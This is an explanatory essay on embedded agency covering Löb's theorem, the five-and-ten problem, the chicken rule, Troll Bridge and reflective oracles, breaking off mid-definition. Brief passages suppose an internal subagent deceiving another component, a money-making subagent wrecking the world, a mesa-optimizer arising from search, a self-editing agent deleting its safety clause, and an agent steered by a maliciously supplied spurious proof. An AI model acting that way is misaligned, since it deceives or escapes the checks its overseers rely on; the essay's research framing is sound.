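# Self-reference and subagents as unsolved problems for embedded agents with broad action spaces

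## Agents that are part of the world they act on

Embedded agency is the study of agents that belong to the environment they reason about and act on. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a robot or an idealised program. People and robots are made of the same matter as their surroundings and are far smaller than those surroundings, and some of their possible actions would change how they think afterwards. Most of the mathematics of rational choice instead describes an agent that stands outside its environment, receiving observations through one fixed channel and sending out actions through another.

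*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the obstacles to a theory of such agents. Demski and Garrabrant were both researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. They had published the same material as a series of posts in 2018 and substantially revised it in August 2020, according to MIRI's *Embedded Agency* page.

### Outside the game and inside it

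*Embedded Agents*, the opening post of Demski and Garrabrant's series, sets out the contrast with two characters. One of them, Alexei, plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold every game he might be playing in his head, and is uncertain only about which one he is playing. He never has to think about himself, because no button alters his brain. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like him dualistic.

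Emmy acts in the real world and is part of it. Her decision is a fact about the world she is deciding about, and her head is too small to hold an accurate model of it.

The best-known formal version of Alexei is Marcus Hutter's AIXI. AIXI starts from the list of all programs that could be generating its observations and rewards, and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of program length. It drops the programs that disagree with what has happened so far. Then, for each possible action, it adds up the rewards that the remaining programs predict, multiplied by the programs' weights, assuming that it also chooses well at every later step. It takes the action with the highest total. Under some assumptions, AIXI provably does reasonably well in every computable environment. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so the agent consists of what Demski and Garrabrant call "a more powerful sort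 of stuff" than anything in the worlds it considers.

That mismatch causes trouble as soon as the world contains a second AIXI, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains. The second agent is part of the first agent's environment. An environment with an AIXI in it is not lower semicomputable, which means that no program can approximate its probabilities from below. The true environment is therefore missing from the first agent's list, and the theorems about AIXI's good behaviour no longer apply, because they assume that the true environment is on the list.

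An agent can lose a theoretical guarantee without failing, and the literature has sometimes blurred the two. The most obvious repair is to let AIXI's universal prior cover its own actions as well as its observations. Researchers have usually assumed, without proof, that this fails, according to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The paper analyses this variant, which it calls "joint AIXI", and reports both positive and negative results.

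Demski and Garrabrant give four marks of an embedded agent:

- It has no well-defined input and output channels.
- It is smaller than its environment.
- It can reason about itself and improve itself.
- Its parts resemble the parts of its environment.

They warn against treating these as separate. An agent can improve itself only because it has parts it can change. A world much larger than the agent can also contain copies of it, which makes its output channel hard to define. If two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, they make the same decisions, and it is unclear whether a choice by the first controls one body or both. The textbook Bayesian method starts with a collection of complete hypotheses about the world and eliminates those that the evidence contradicts, but Emmy is too small to store even one complete hypothesis. Unlike Alexei, she also faces logical uncertainty,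 meaning she is unsure what follows from things she already knows.

### What arg max takes for granted

An action is one of the options open to an agent at a given moment, and the set of all of them is its action space, A. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation, or to every history of observations. The simplest account of how a dualistic agent chooses is

arg max f(a), over all a in A,

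where f gives each action a score. If f(left) = 3 and f(right) = 7, arg max returns "right". Most optimization is some variant on this, as Demski and Garrabrant point out.

The formula implicitly requires f to have a value for every action in A, including those the agent will not take. Alexei's game easily meets this requirement because it accepts any button press as input, so his world is a function of his action. He can run the game in his head with "left", reset it, and run it again with "right".

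Emmy's world has no such slot. Her choice results from a physical process inside the world, and that process has only one outcome in the world's history. Suppose she is a deterministic program with a fixed input. Asking for the score of an action she won't take then means asking what would happen if the program returned something it does not return on that input. Taken literally, this supposition contradicts itself, but she still needs an answer because choosing consists of comparing options. A claim about what would happen if an agent took some action is called a counterfactual, and an agent can get counterfactuals wrong even when its options are a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill.

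### A chess program and a soldering iron

A chess program has twenty legal moves at the start of a game, and each one moves a piece to another square. The program runs on a physical computer, so strictly speaking it too is embedded. This causes no problems because no chess move rewrites the program's method of evaluating positions, copies the program to another machine or starts a second engine. A model of the board, the rules and the opponent includes everything a move could affect, so the program can go on as if it were Alexei.

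Suppose a robot that holds a soldering iron and can edit its own code has the same goal of winning at chess. Besides moving pieces, it can install a faster processor, replace its evaluation routine, load its code onto another computer and have the copy study endgames, or build a machine to watch the opponent's preparation. An action space is broad when it contains options like these, which let an agent change its own workings, copy itself or build other agents. The goal and the arg max are unchanged, but the action space A is larger.

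Some of the added actions change the robot's own decision-making. To score "replace the evaluation routine", the robot has to predict how well it will play afterwards, when it may be able to look further ahead than it can now. If it could already work out all those later moves, it would have no use for the new routine. So it has to judge the new routine's reasoning without knowing which moves that reasoning will produce, and it has to do so using much the same kind of reasoning. This is a practical form of self-reference. The chess program doesn't have this problem because its policy doesn't change.

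Other actions add new agents to the world. The copy on the second computer will receive its own observations and choose its own actions. The endgame machine has only part of the original goal. Scoring such an action requires predicting agents that may be predicting the robot.

There is little difference between an agent changing itself and building another agent. Demski lists tools and successor agents among the ways an agent made of parts can become more capable. A robot that builds a better robot and then switches itself off achieves the same result as one that rewrites its own code, and the term "successor" applies in both cases.

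### Subagents in the world and subagents in the head

"Subagent" has two senses. A built subagent is a separate agent that the original agent creates in its environment, like the endgame machine. An internal subagent is a part of the agent that itself pursues a goal, whether or not anyone intended it to.

Demski and Garrabrant distinguish subagents created intentionally from those created unintentionally. Their intended case is an agent that wants to save the world, needs money to do it, and sets up a subagent whose only goal is to make money. The subagent may then propose plans that look purely commercial but would wreck the world for a larger profit. The unintended case arises from search, because any search through a space rich enough to contain agents may return one. Researchers call that agent a mesa-optimizer if it does its own optimizing. Demski and Garrabrant suspect that the intended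 cases may not be that hard, provided one already knows how to delegate a goal robustly. But nobody can design every part explicitly. Once a problem-solver has split up the task as far as it knows how, it has to fall back on trial and error.

Subagents also differ in where they are located, whether or not they were created intentionally. One built outside the agent has its own sensors, acts on the world directly, and can keep running after its builder has stopped, while an internal one acts through what it passes to the rest of the system. Demski and Garrabrant sketch a deliberately crude design in which one component forms beliefs and another uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the second becomes much more capable than the first, it may do better by fooling the first than by achieving anything. They admit the design is unrealistic, but it shows how an agent could have an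 adversary within itself.

### How a program can contain its own code

Several of the formal cases involve an agent whose source code mentions that same source code. This looks impossible at first, since a text that contains a full copy of itself plus anything else ought to be longer than itself. The way round it is quining, which the writer Douglas Hofstadter named after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Here is a complete Python program that prints its own text:

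`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

The quoted part is a template with a gap at %r. The last instruction fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template, and the result is the whole line.

The same trick works for any task. *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* (Fenner, 2024) gives the general result, which Stephen Kleene first proved in the 1930s. For any program A that takes a program text and an input w, there is a program R that behaves on w exactly as A does when given R's own text and w. To construct R, let F be a program that reads the text of any program M and writes a new program with the instructions "run M on M's own text, call the result r, then do A with r and w". Running F on its own text outputs R. The first instruction in R is therefore to run F on F's own text, which produces the text of R.

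A double version lets two programs refer to themselves and to each other. Modeling an embedded agent requires this because the agent program reasons about the world program that runs it.

Fenner also describes a program that searches for a proof, in some fixed formal system, that it will run forever. If it finds one, it halts, and the system has proved something false. So if the system proves only truths, there is no such proof, and the program does run forever. The system cannot prove this true statement, which is the main idea of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. The program also closely resembles the agents of decision theory, since its behavior depends on what can be proved about that behavior.

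### Provability and Löb's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems. The usual example is Peano Arithmetic, which deals with the whole numbers. Sentences and proofs are strings of symbols, so logicians can number them, and "there is a proof of P in this system" then becomes a statement about numbers that the system can itself express. The shorthand is □P. The box always refers to some particular system, here T. For Peano Arithmetic and systems like it, three rules hold:

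- If T proves P, then T proves □P.
- T proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- T proves □P → □□P.

The sentence □P → P, "if P is provable, then P", is not on the list. It looks harmless because everyone who uses Peano Arithmetic believes its theorems are true.

The first obstacle is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which shows that no consistent system with a modest amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency. A system is consistent if it does not prove ⊥, a fixed falsehood such as "0 is not equal to 0", so the sentence ¬□⊥ expresses its consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that the theorem concerns only derivation inside the system, and that mathematicians may still have a conclusive argument for the system's consistency from outside it. A system's proof of its own consistency would provide little assurance anyway, because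 an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including the one that asserts its consistency.

Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 extends the point from ⊥ to every sentence. Leon Henkin had asked three years earlier about a sentence that asserts its own provability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts. Löb answered by proving that if T proves □P → P, then T proves P. A system can therefore establish "if P is provable, then P is true" only for the P it already proves.

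*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* introduces Löb's proof with a similar joke proof that Santa Claus exists. Let S be the sentence "if S is true ...". Suppose S is true. Then the conditional holds and its first half is true, so Santa Claus exists. We have now shown that if S is true, then Santa Claus exists, which is S itself. So S is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable". Assume that T proves □P → P.

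1. By the logical counterpart of quining, there is a sentence S for which T proves S ↔ (□S → P).
2. From this and the first two rules, T proves □S → (□□S → □P).
3. The third rule supplies □S → □□S, so T proves □S → □P.
4. With the assumption □P → P, T proves □S → P.
5. By step 1, that last sentence is equivalent to S. So T proves S, and by the first rule T proves □S.
6. Steps 4 and 5 together give P.

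This argument can be formalized in T, which gives the compact form □(□P → P) → □P. Substituting ⊥ for P gives Gödel's second theorem, because □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥.

Löb's theorem causes two problems for agents. Suppose a program acts on proofs about its own behaviour, and finding a proof of P would lead it to act in a way that makes P true. If T can prove this, then T proves □P → P, and therefore P, even when P describes a bad choice. This is how the five-and-ten problem arises. The second problem affects an agent that would like to approve a successor because whatever the successor proves is true. The agent needs □P → P for sentences it has not yet proved, but by Löb's theorem T proves □P → P only when it also proves P. MIRI's researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. In his introduction to the theorem, which MIRI announced in *New report* (2015), Patrick LaVictoire traces the institute's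 interest in the theorem to the self-reference that arises "when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe".

### What the puzzles are for

Demski and Garrabrant name the risk from advanced AI as one of the main reasons researchers have urged work on these problems, but they say that in most cases they aren't trying to connect a given puzzle to a given failure of an AI system. They are certainly not imagining future systems written in second-order logic, and the banknote example is not a prediction that real machines will search through proofs before acting. The afterword to the posts, MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities*, calls embedded agency "a very important and central place where I feel confused". The concern is that current ideas of what an agent is, and what it means to choose, don't carry over to agents like Emmy, and that people who build powerful optimizers with those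 ideas would be in a bad position.

Demski and Garrabrant leave open whether AI developers need these particular insights, saying that the arguments are long. They also concede, against their own case, that evolution produced human brains by brute-force search, without any understanding of these problems. Capable embedded agents can evidently exist before anyone has a theory of them. Demski and Garrabrant hope a theory would give confidence in how such a system will behave, with less reliance on trial and error. An agent that provably takes the five dollars is therefore useful as a counterexample to a definition of rational choice, even if nobody ever builds one.

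## Choosing between five and ten dollars

An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant write this situation as two short programs, U for the universe and A for the agent. Each can refer to the other's code by quining.

```
U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5

A():
    search, up to a set limit, for proofs of sentences of the form
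        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
    if one turns up with x > y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

The universe pays the agent whichever amount it picks, five or ten dollars. The agent searches for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA) that taking the five pays x and taking the ten pays y, trying 0, 5 and 10 for each. It takes the five only if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and otherwise takes the ten. If the search limit is high enough, the agent takes the five, even though we would expect no such proof to exist.

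### How the bad proof comes about

In PA, "X → Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. If X is false, the whole conditional is true whatever Y happens to be. Let P be the sentence

(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0).

The second half looks plainly wrong, since the ten-dollar bill pays ten dollars. PA can nevertheless reason as follows.

1. Suppose PA proves P. Then the agent's search turns up a proof that favours the five (this one, if no other comes first), and A returns 5.
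2. U runs A, gets 5 and returns 5. So the first half of P is true.
3. Since A returned 5, "A() = 10" is false. That makes the second half of P true as well.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. PA has now proved □P → P.
5. Löb's theorem turns a proof of □P → P into a proof of P. So PA proves P.
6. The agent finds that proof and returns 5.

The reasoning is valid, and P is true. The agent rejects the ten because "if I take the ten, I get nothing", which is true only because it rejects the ten. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Their more general term, which also covers agents that don't work by proofs, is "spurious counterfactual", meaning a claim that an untaken action would turn out badly, which is true only because the agent doesn't take it. More thought won't correct the mistake, and experience can't because the agent never takes the ten.

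Benja Fallenstein first noticed the problem, according to *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. The agent in that post receives a proof from outside, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. A malicious supplier can steer the agent with a spurious proof that passes the check, without telling it anything false.

Step 1 leaves out a detail. The agent stops at its limit, so "PA proves P" has to mean that PA proves P within that limit, but Löb's theorem covers proofs of any length. Andrew Critch's bounded version of the theorem applies once the limit is large enough, though how large is unsettled. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) poses this as an open problem: given a proof of □P → P that is k symbols long, how long can the shortest proof of P be? *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalizes programs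 with bounded proof searches in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, but some of its theorems explicitly assume an answer to an open question about proof length.

### A Bayesian agent divides by zero

Switching from proofs to probabilities doesn't get rid of the trouble. The usual Bayesian method values an action by conditioning on it, which means looking only at the cases where the agent takes that action and averaging the payoff over them. The probability of B given A is

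P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

A textbook Bayesian assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. If it knows its own code, and the code is deterministic, then it knows which bill it will take. Suppose it will take the five. Then the probability that it takes the ten is 0, and so is the probability that it takes the ten and gets $10. The probability of getting $10 given that it takes the ten is therefore 0/0, which is undefined. Unlike the proof-searching agent, which could prove any payoff for the bill it didn't take, the Bayesian agent has no payoff for that bill. An agent that takes the ten gets more money, but it can't conclude that the ten was better, because it has no payoff for the five.

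The undefined fraction may be the smaller difficulty. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), point out that even when the conditional probability is defined, it can include correlations irrelevant to the choice. Conditioning on "the agent takes the ten" also changes the probabilities of whatever might have caused the agent to take it, when the agent only wants to know what taking it would lead to.

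### Reordering the search

The program above is somewhat rigged, as Demski and Garrabrant admit, because finding a proof can only lead it to take the five, and it takes the ten only by default. A fairer agent would look for any proof about what the two bills pay and take the better one. This agent does well if it tries short proofs first, because "five pays 5 and ten pays 10" follows almost immediately from reading U.

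This works only while the universe is easy to reason about. If someone replaces U with a program that provably behaves the same way but is much harder to follow, the genuine proof has to cover all that extra code. The spurious proof depends on what the agent does, so it doesn't need to cover that code and hardly gets any longer. The agent therefore finds the spurious proof first.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) works out what the agent has to know about itself for the argument to go through. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which chooses whole policies instead of single actions.) The agent has an oracle that answers whether PA proves a given sentence. For each action, it tries the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves. Suppose it tries 0 first for the ten, and PA proves that it takes the five. Then PA also proves that it doesn't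 take the ten and so, vacuously, that the ten pays 0. The agent records 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, and takes the five. So if PA proves that the agent takes the five, the agent does take it. PA can prove this conditional, and by Löb's theorem it then proves that the agent takes the five. The argument requires the agent to know that it tries 0 before 10, so its knowledge of its own search order leads it to take the smaller payoff.

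### Doubt about the hardware

Real agents are never certain what they will do. An agent may know its own code perfectly and still not know whether the chip running it is about to fail. It therefore gives every action at least a small probability, so the conditional probability of an outcome given an action is always defined.

Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why this often doesn't help. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still have the usual problem within that 95%. And the part of its probability that does yield a value may yield a bad one. They imagine an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. In that case it would be insane, and much else would go wrong too. The future therefore looks terrible conditional on going right, so the agent goes left, even though the right-hand path may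 be pleasant.

The same thing can happen with the banknotes. If the agent takes the ten only when its circuits have failed, and an agent with failed circuits tends to drop the money, then the expected payoff conditional on taking the ten is low. The agent's probabilities are correct, but it shouldn't base its choice on this payoff, which reflects the failed circuits rather than the effect of taking the ten.

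### Trying each action at random

An agent that repeatedly faces similar choices can learn what taking the ten pays by sometimes taking it. Under epsilon-exploration, the agent takes each action with some small probability, epsilon, regardless of how good it currently thinks that action is. Over enough rounds, it collects data on every option and corrects any false belief that the ten pays nothing.

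The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it could, it might treat exploratory rounds as a special case and learn nothing from them about ordinary ones. Demski and Garrabrant suggest having the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do next.

Exploration is risky when some actions can't be undone. In the discussion under Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), the post that first presented this material, Garrabrant notes that an exploring agent will sometimes do something irreversible, such as shutting itself off. A broader action space contains more actions of this kind.

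A commenter there proposed a version in which every action keeps an infinitesimal probability ε, so that conditional expectations are always defined but the randomness has a negligible effect on the payoff. Suppose this agent proved that the five pays 5 and the ten pays 0. It would then put all but ε of its probability on the five and expect 5 − 5ε. In fact it would get 5 + 5ε, so acting on the proof no longer makes the proof true. Garrabrant objected that a private source of randomness, guaranteed to affect nothing else in the world, amounts to a ready-made separation between agent and environment. To illustrate this, he added a twin with the same code and a checker that pays both of them nothing if they choose differently. The safeguard makes the agent disregard proofs about its own choice, but the Löbian argument can now use proofs about the twin's choice instead. The commenter replied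 that the twin randomises too, so the agent cannot prove that they will match.

Even when exploration is safe and takes few resources, it can mislead an agent. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an epsilon-explorer applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants someone who would not steal, and is either an excellent judge of character or able to read the applicant's source code. A theft that results from a random exploration step may be very profitable, because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it and may not think a one-off is worth punishing. Stealing as a normal action is a bad idea, because the interviewer would see it coming. Exploration therefore gives the agent accurate data about unpredictable thefts, when it needs to know what happens after predictable ones.

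### Taking the action one has ruled out

The best repair for the original problem looks perverse. Vladimir Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) gives the agent an oracle for what some formal system S can prove, and three steps:

1. If S proves that the agent will not take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff that S proves would follow from it.
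3. Take the action with the highest payoff found.

The first step is called playing chicken with the universe, or the chicken rule. Vladimir Nesov, who devised it, stated it as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

Slepnev's proof that the agent chooses well is about a different puzzle, but it carries over directly to the banknotes. S proves from the code of U alone that taking the five pays 5 and taking the ten pays 10. Suppose S also proved that taking the ten pays 0. Since U can't return both 10 and 0, S would then prove that the agent doesn't take the ten, which is the proof the spurious argument needed. But by the first step, that proof would make the agent take the ten, so S would have proved something false. So as long as S proves only truths, it proves only the correct payoffs, and the agent takes the ten.

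Benson-Tilsen shows that few milder rules would work. Among agents that go through payoffs in a known order, only those that start with the highest imaginable payoff for every action are guaranteed to take the best action whatever the true payoffs are. This is the chicken rule in another form, because if PA proved that the agent would not take some action, the agent would credit that action with the maximum payoff and take it.

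One drawback of the rule is that it works by deliberately keeping the agent ignorant of its own behaviour. Benson-Tilsen adds that an agent able to edit its own source code might delete the clause, and that nobody had shown whether it would. The obvious probabilistic version, which takes any action the agent assigns probability zero, may only raise those probabilities to something infinitesimal. Garrabrant points out that the rule also assumes an agent that knows everything its axioms imply. A real theorem prover might never prove "I take the five" but happen to prove "I take the five and 1 + 1 = 2". The rule wouldn't trigger, and the agent could complete the spurious argument from there.

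### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* describes a problem, found by Sam Eisenstat, that also defeats the chicken rule. An agent gets +10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for going through the stream instead. If it crosses for a dumb reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the first version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent.

The agent takes whichever action has the highest payoff it can prove, a method that normally avoids the five-and-ten trap. Since the stream provably gives 0, its rule comes down to this: cross if PA proves that crossing gives +10, and otherwise take the stream. Let P be "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". PA can reason:

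1. Suppose PA proves P, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing gives +10. So PA proves that crossing gives +10 and also that it gives −10, and therefore that the agent doesn't cross.
3. But the agent did cross, after a search that succeeded in finitely many steps, and PA can verify any such search. So PA also proves that the agent crosses. PA is inconsistent.
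4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
5. So if PA proves P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.

The agent finds this proof and wades through the stream. Demski doesn't fault the decision, since an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove PA consistent and so can't prove the bridge safe. He objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have blown up, as if stepping onto it could make arithmetic inconsistent.

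In Demski's second version, a probabilistic agent also refuses to cross, even though it should be able to weigh a small risk against a large gain. The agent crosses if it assigns crossing probability zero (the chicken rule again) and otherwise goes by expected payoff. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the zero-probability clause. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing gives −10, and crosses anyway. The stream has a better payoff, so the agent must have crossed because of the clause, and the bridge blows up. By Löb's theorem, this argument again yields a proof that crossing gives −10, so the agent doesn't cross. The argument uses only the fact that an explosion is worse than the stream, so the agent would refuse even if an explosion were only 0.000001 worse and a safe crossing still gave 10. It isn't weighing the risk at all, and here refusing is the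 wrong choice by any ordinary standard.

Random exploration does no better if the troll counts it as a dumb reason for crossing. Demski thinks this is fair because exploring, like playing chicken, forces the agent to take actions its own reasoning doesn't recommend. An agent that learns probabilities for mathematical sentences by logical induction can cross safely for many rounds, collecting +10 each time, but it stops crossing once it finds the Löbian proof. A plain reinforcement learner, which doesn't reason about proofs, can keep crossing if it starts out confident enough that crossing is good.

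One reader of Demski's post thought the agent's reasoning sounded sane: if it crosses, it must have proved that it is consistent, and only an inconsistent reasoner can prove that, so it had better not cross. Demski concedes that the reasoning isn't obviously pathological, but responds with an example from chess. To judge a move, a player has to work out its consequences without first assuming "I'd have to be mad to play this". Otherwise the player may reason in a circle, avoiding a move only because it looks insane, when it looks insane only because the player avoids it.

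Demski calls this a catch-22. Dropping the chicken rule brings back spurious proofs, which are much more common than troll bridges, but keeping it leaves the agent vulnerable to Troll Bridge. He allows that the problem may be too hard, and that agents may have to remain vulnerable to it.

Eisenstat's example was originally meant to refute Garrabrant's conjecture that the real consequences of an untaken action are those with much shorter proofs than their opposites. An earlier mathematical version of the bridge, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, gives the agent's search a length limit n. The length of the proof of the bad outcome then grows only as the logarithm of n, while any proof of the good outcome must be longer than n, since the agent would otherwise find it and act on it. The conjecture therefore picks the bad outcome, which is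 the wrong answer. The post attributes the error to reasoning backwards from the agent's action to what must have caused it, namely a successful proof search in a broken system. That is valid logic, but a person who asks "what if I crossed?" wants to reason forwards from crossing to its effects.

### Are counterfactuals just made up?

Perhaps there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had taken the other bill. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) comes close to this view by distinguishing two kinds of counterfactual. A "raw" counterfactual describes a consistent alternative world in which a different sort of agent makes a different choice. A "decision" counterfactual keeps the agent as it is until the moment of choice and then has it magically do something else, which is inconsistent. A reader's reply to the post *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory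 Problems in Linear Logic* is even more deflationary. The reader argues that the five-and-ten problem arises because researchers used the "if" of logic in place of the "if" in "what if", and that it is unsurprising that this substitution fails in some cases.

I think that is right about the proof-searching agent, but it doesn't fix the Bayesian agent's 0/0 or provide a replacement for the logical "if".

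A commenter on *Decision Theory* argued that an agent that examines its code and sees that it will take the ten can stop there, because anyone who took the five would be a different agent. Nesov asked in reply what the agent should do if it examines its code and gets five as the answer. If it stopped there, it would take the five, but it doesn't yet know whether that result describes its real situation or an impossible one, so it needs some way of responding to the result.

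Demski and Garrabrant take seriously the view that we may be fooling ourselves in thinking that correct counterfactuals exist. They suggest that the right answer looks obvious to people because people look at the problem from outside. We described the two banknotes, then put an agent in, and could try another agent if the first did badly. By then we had already divided the world into an agent and everything else, "which is most of the work". Still, they don't think that calling counterfactuals "subjective, invented by the agent" clears up the mystery, because intelligent agents do *something* when they make decisions, and it usually works.

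People take the ten without difficulty. If someone about to take it is asked what would happen if they took the five, they may say something absurd, like "I'd have to be blind". This does no harm because the absurd belief is about the worse option. The formal agent has an equally absurd belief about the better option, which keeps it from taking the ten. If both beliefs are made up, a theory of choice still has to explain why one leads the person to the ten and the other leads the formal agent to the five.

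### Accounts from 2025 and 2026

One approach is to make sense of impossible suppositions directly. For a deterministic program that returns 5, "A() returns 10" is logically false, so it holds in no possible world. The standard philosophical account, from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, evaluates a conditional by looking at the closest possible worlds where its supposition holds. If there are no such worlds, every conclusion counts as true, and the agent can again conclude "if I take the ten, I get nothing". Philosophers call these conditionals counterpossibles, and some have added impossible worlds so that a few counterpossibles come out false. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) belongs to that literature. To use such a logic, an agent would also need a measure of closeness that places the impossible world where the ten pays $10 nearer than the one where it pays nothing, so the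 measure itself would have to supply the missing counterfactuals.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* keeps Bayesian conditioning but gives agents beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, so they predict their own actions along with everything else. If an action has probability zero in one universe, taking it is evidence of living in a different one, and the agent values the action by what happens there. Since the agent's initial beliefs cover every computable universe, it can avoid 0/0 without relying on hardware faults. The universal version requires reflective oracles, idealised devices that go beyond what any ordinary program can compute. As far as I can see, the cosmic-ray objection also applies to it, because the universes in which the agent takes the ten contain a different agent, and conditioning alone doesn't ensure that they are otherwise like this one. The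 paper's agents treat their own choices as evidence, which is the style of reasoning that Demski's probabilistic Troll Bridge is meant to challenge. An agent that also trusted proofs about itself would have to deal with that problem.

The causal approach handles both examples most cleanly. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) describes the world with a set of equations, one for each variable that depends on others. To find out what an action would bring about, one deletes the equation that determines the action, replaces the action with the chosen value in the other equations, and solves them. In the five-and-ten problem, this means writing 10 in place of A() inside U, which gives 10. The calculation no longer includes the agent's own code, so the chosen action can't contradict it. On the bridge, a crossing set from outside implies nothing about arithmetic, so the agent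 can go on thinking that PA is almost certainly consistent, and it crosses. This also blocks the backward step that the earlier version of the bridge exposed.

The method requires somebody to supply the equations, with the agent's action already marked. As Slepnev says in the comments on his post, the code of the universe doesn't come divided into the agent and everything else, so an agent reading it has to find its own copies. According to another comment in the same thread, if we could find every instance of the agent and operate on it, we would already have solved the problem. The method also gives a bad answer to the would-be security guard. The interviewer reads the applicant's code before any theft takes place, so deleting the equation for the theft doesn't change the job offer, and stealing appears to carry no penalty.

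## Players that predict each other and themselves

An agent's model of the world can fail simply because the model is part of the world. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with someone who has to draw an accurate map of a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and choose a route that makes it wrong. More careful surveying can't help, because the builders will depart from whatever map is drawn.

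Players in a game can put each other in the same position. Suppose Ann and Ben play rock-paper-scissors, and each can predict the other better than chance. If Ann is going to play rock, Ben foresees it and plays paper. But Ann foresees the paper and plays scissors, so Ben's prediction was wrong.

Game theory handles players that predict each other with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, each player picks each move with probability 1/3, so Ben can predict Ann's probabilities correctly and still be unable to exploit them. Demski and Garrabrant object that this works only if the players are told what their world is like, while a theory of embedded agents should explain how they could find out. The approach also treats players as a special category, separate from everything else in the world.

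A predictor that announces its predictions to the agent causes a related difficulty. If the agent always does the opposite of what is predicted, no accurate predictor can tell it anything about its next move. If the agent sometimes acts as predicted, the predictor can steer it by choosing which of several self-fulfilling predictions to announce.

### The opponent missing from the prior

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, consider an even simpler game, matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match, while the second wins if they differ. Both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code.

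If each program predicts the other by running it, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on forever, so neither ever makes a move. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program eventually stops, doesn't solve this. The opponent has the oracle too, and a halting oracle can't in general determine whether programs that use one will stop.

The players might instead learn about each other from experience. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that this can work when players repeat a game they know. Each player starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the strategies the others might be using, and always plays a best response to its current beliefs. If every prior gives positive probability (the "grain of truth") to the strategies the others actually use, play comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium.

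The condition is hard to meet because the other players are also playing best responses to their beliefs. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the only strategies in the prior are "cooperate until round t, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever", with one strategy for each t and one that never defects first. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the prior, so both players have a grain of truth. But if the prior also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response may no longer be in the prior.

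Putting every computable strategy in the prior doesn't work either. For any program that predicts an opponent's next move in matching pennies, another program can run this predictor and play the move it rates less likely. So no computable predictor learns to predict every computable opponent. A predictor that could would have to be uncomputable, and a player who relied on it would generally fall outside the class of computable opponents. AIXI has the same problem when its world contains a second AIXI.

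Adding the missing strategy by hand can leave another one missing, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains. If Ben adds Ann's strategy to his prior, his beliefs change, and so may his best response. His new strategy may be missing from Ann's prior, and if she adds it, her best response may change too. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that already contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), it took 22 years to find a non-trivial class like this.

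### An oracle that can answer at random

The solution is a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. A query has three parts: a program T, an input x and a fraction p between 0 and 1. Roughly, it asks whether T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p. The oracle O answers 1 for yes or 0 for no, and it may choose its answer at random. Leike and colleagues call O reflective if it meets two conditions for every query, where P is the probability when T runs with access to O:

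- If P(T(x) = 1) > p, then O(T, x, p) = 1 with certainty.
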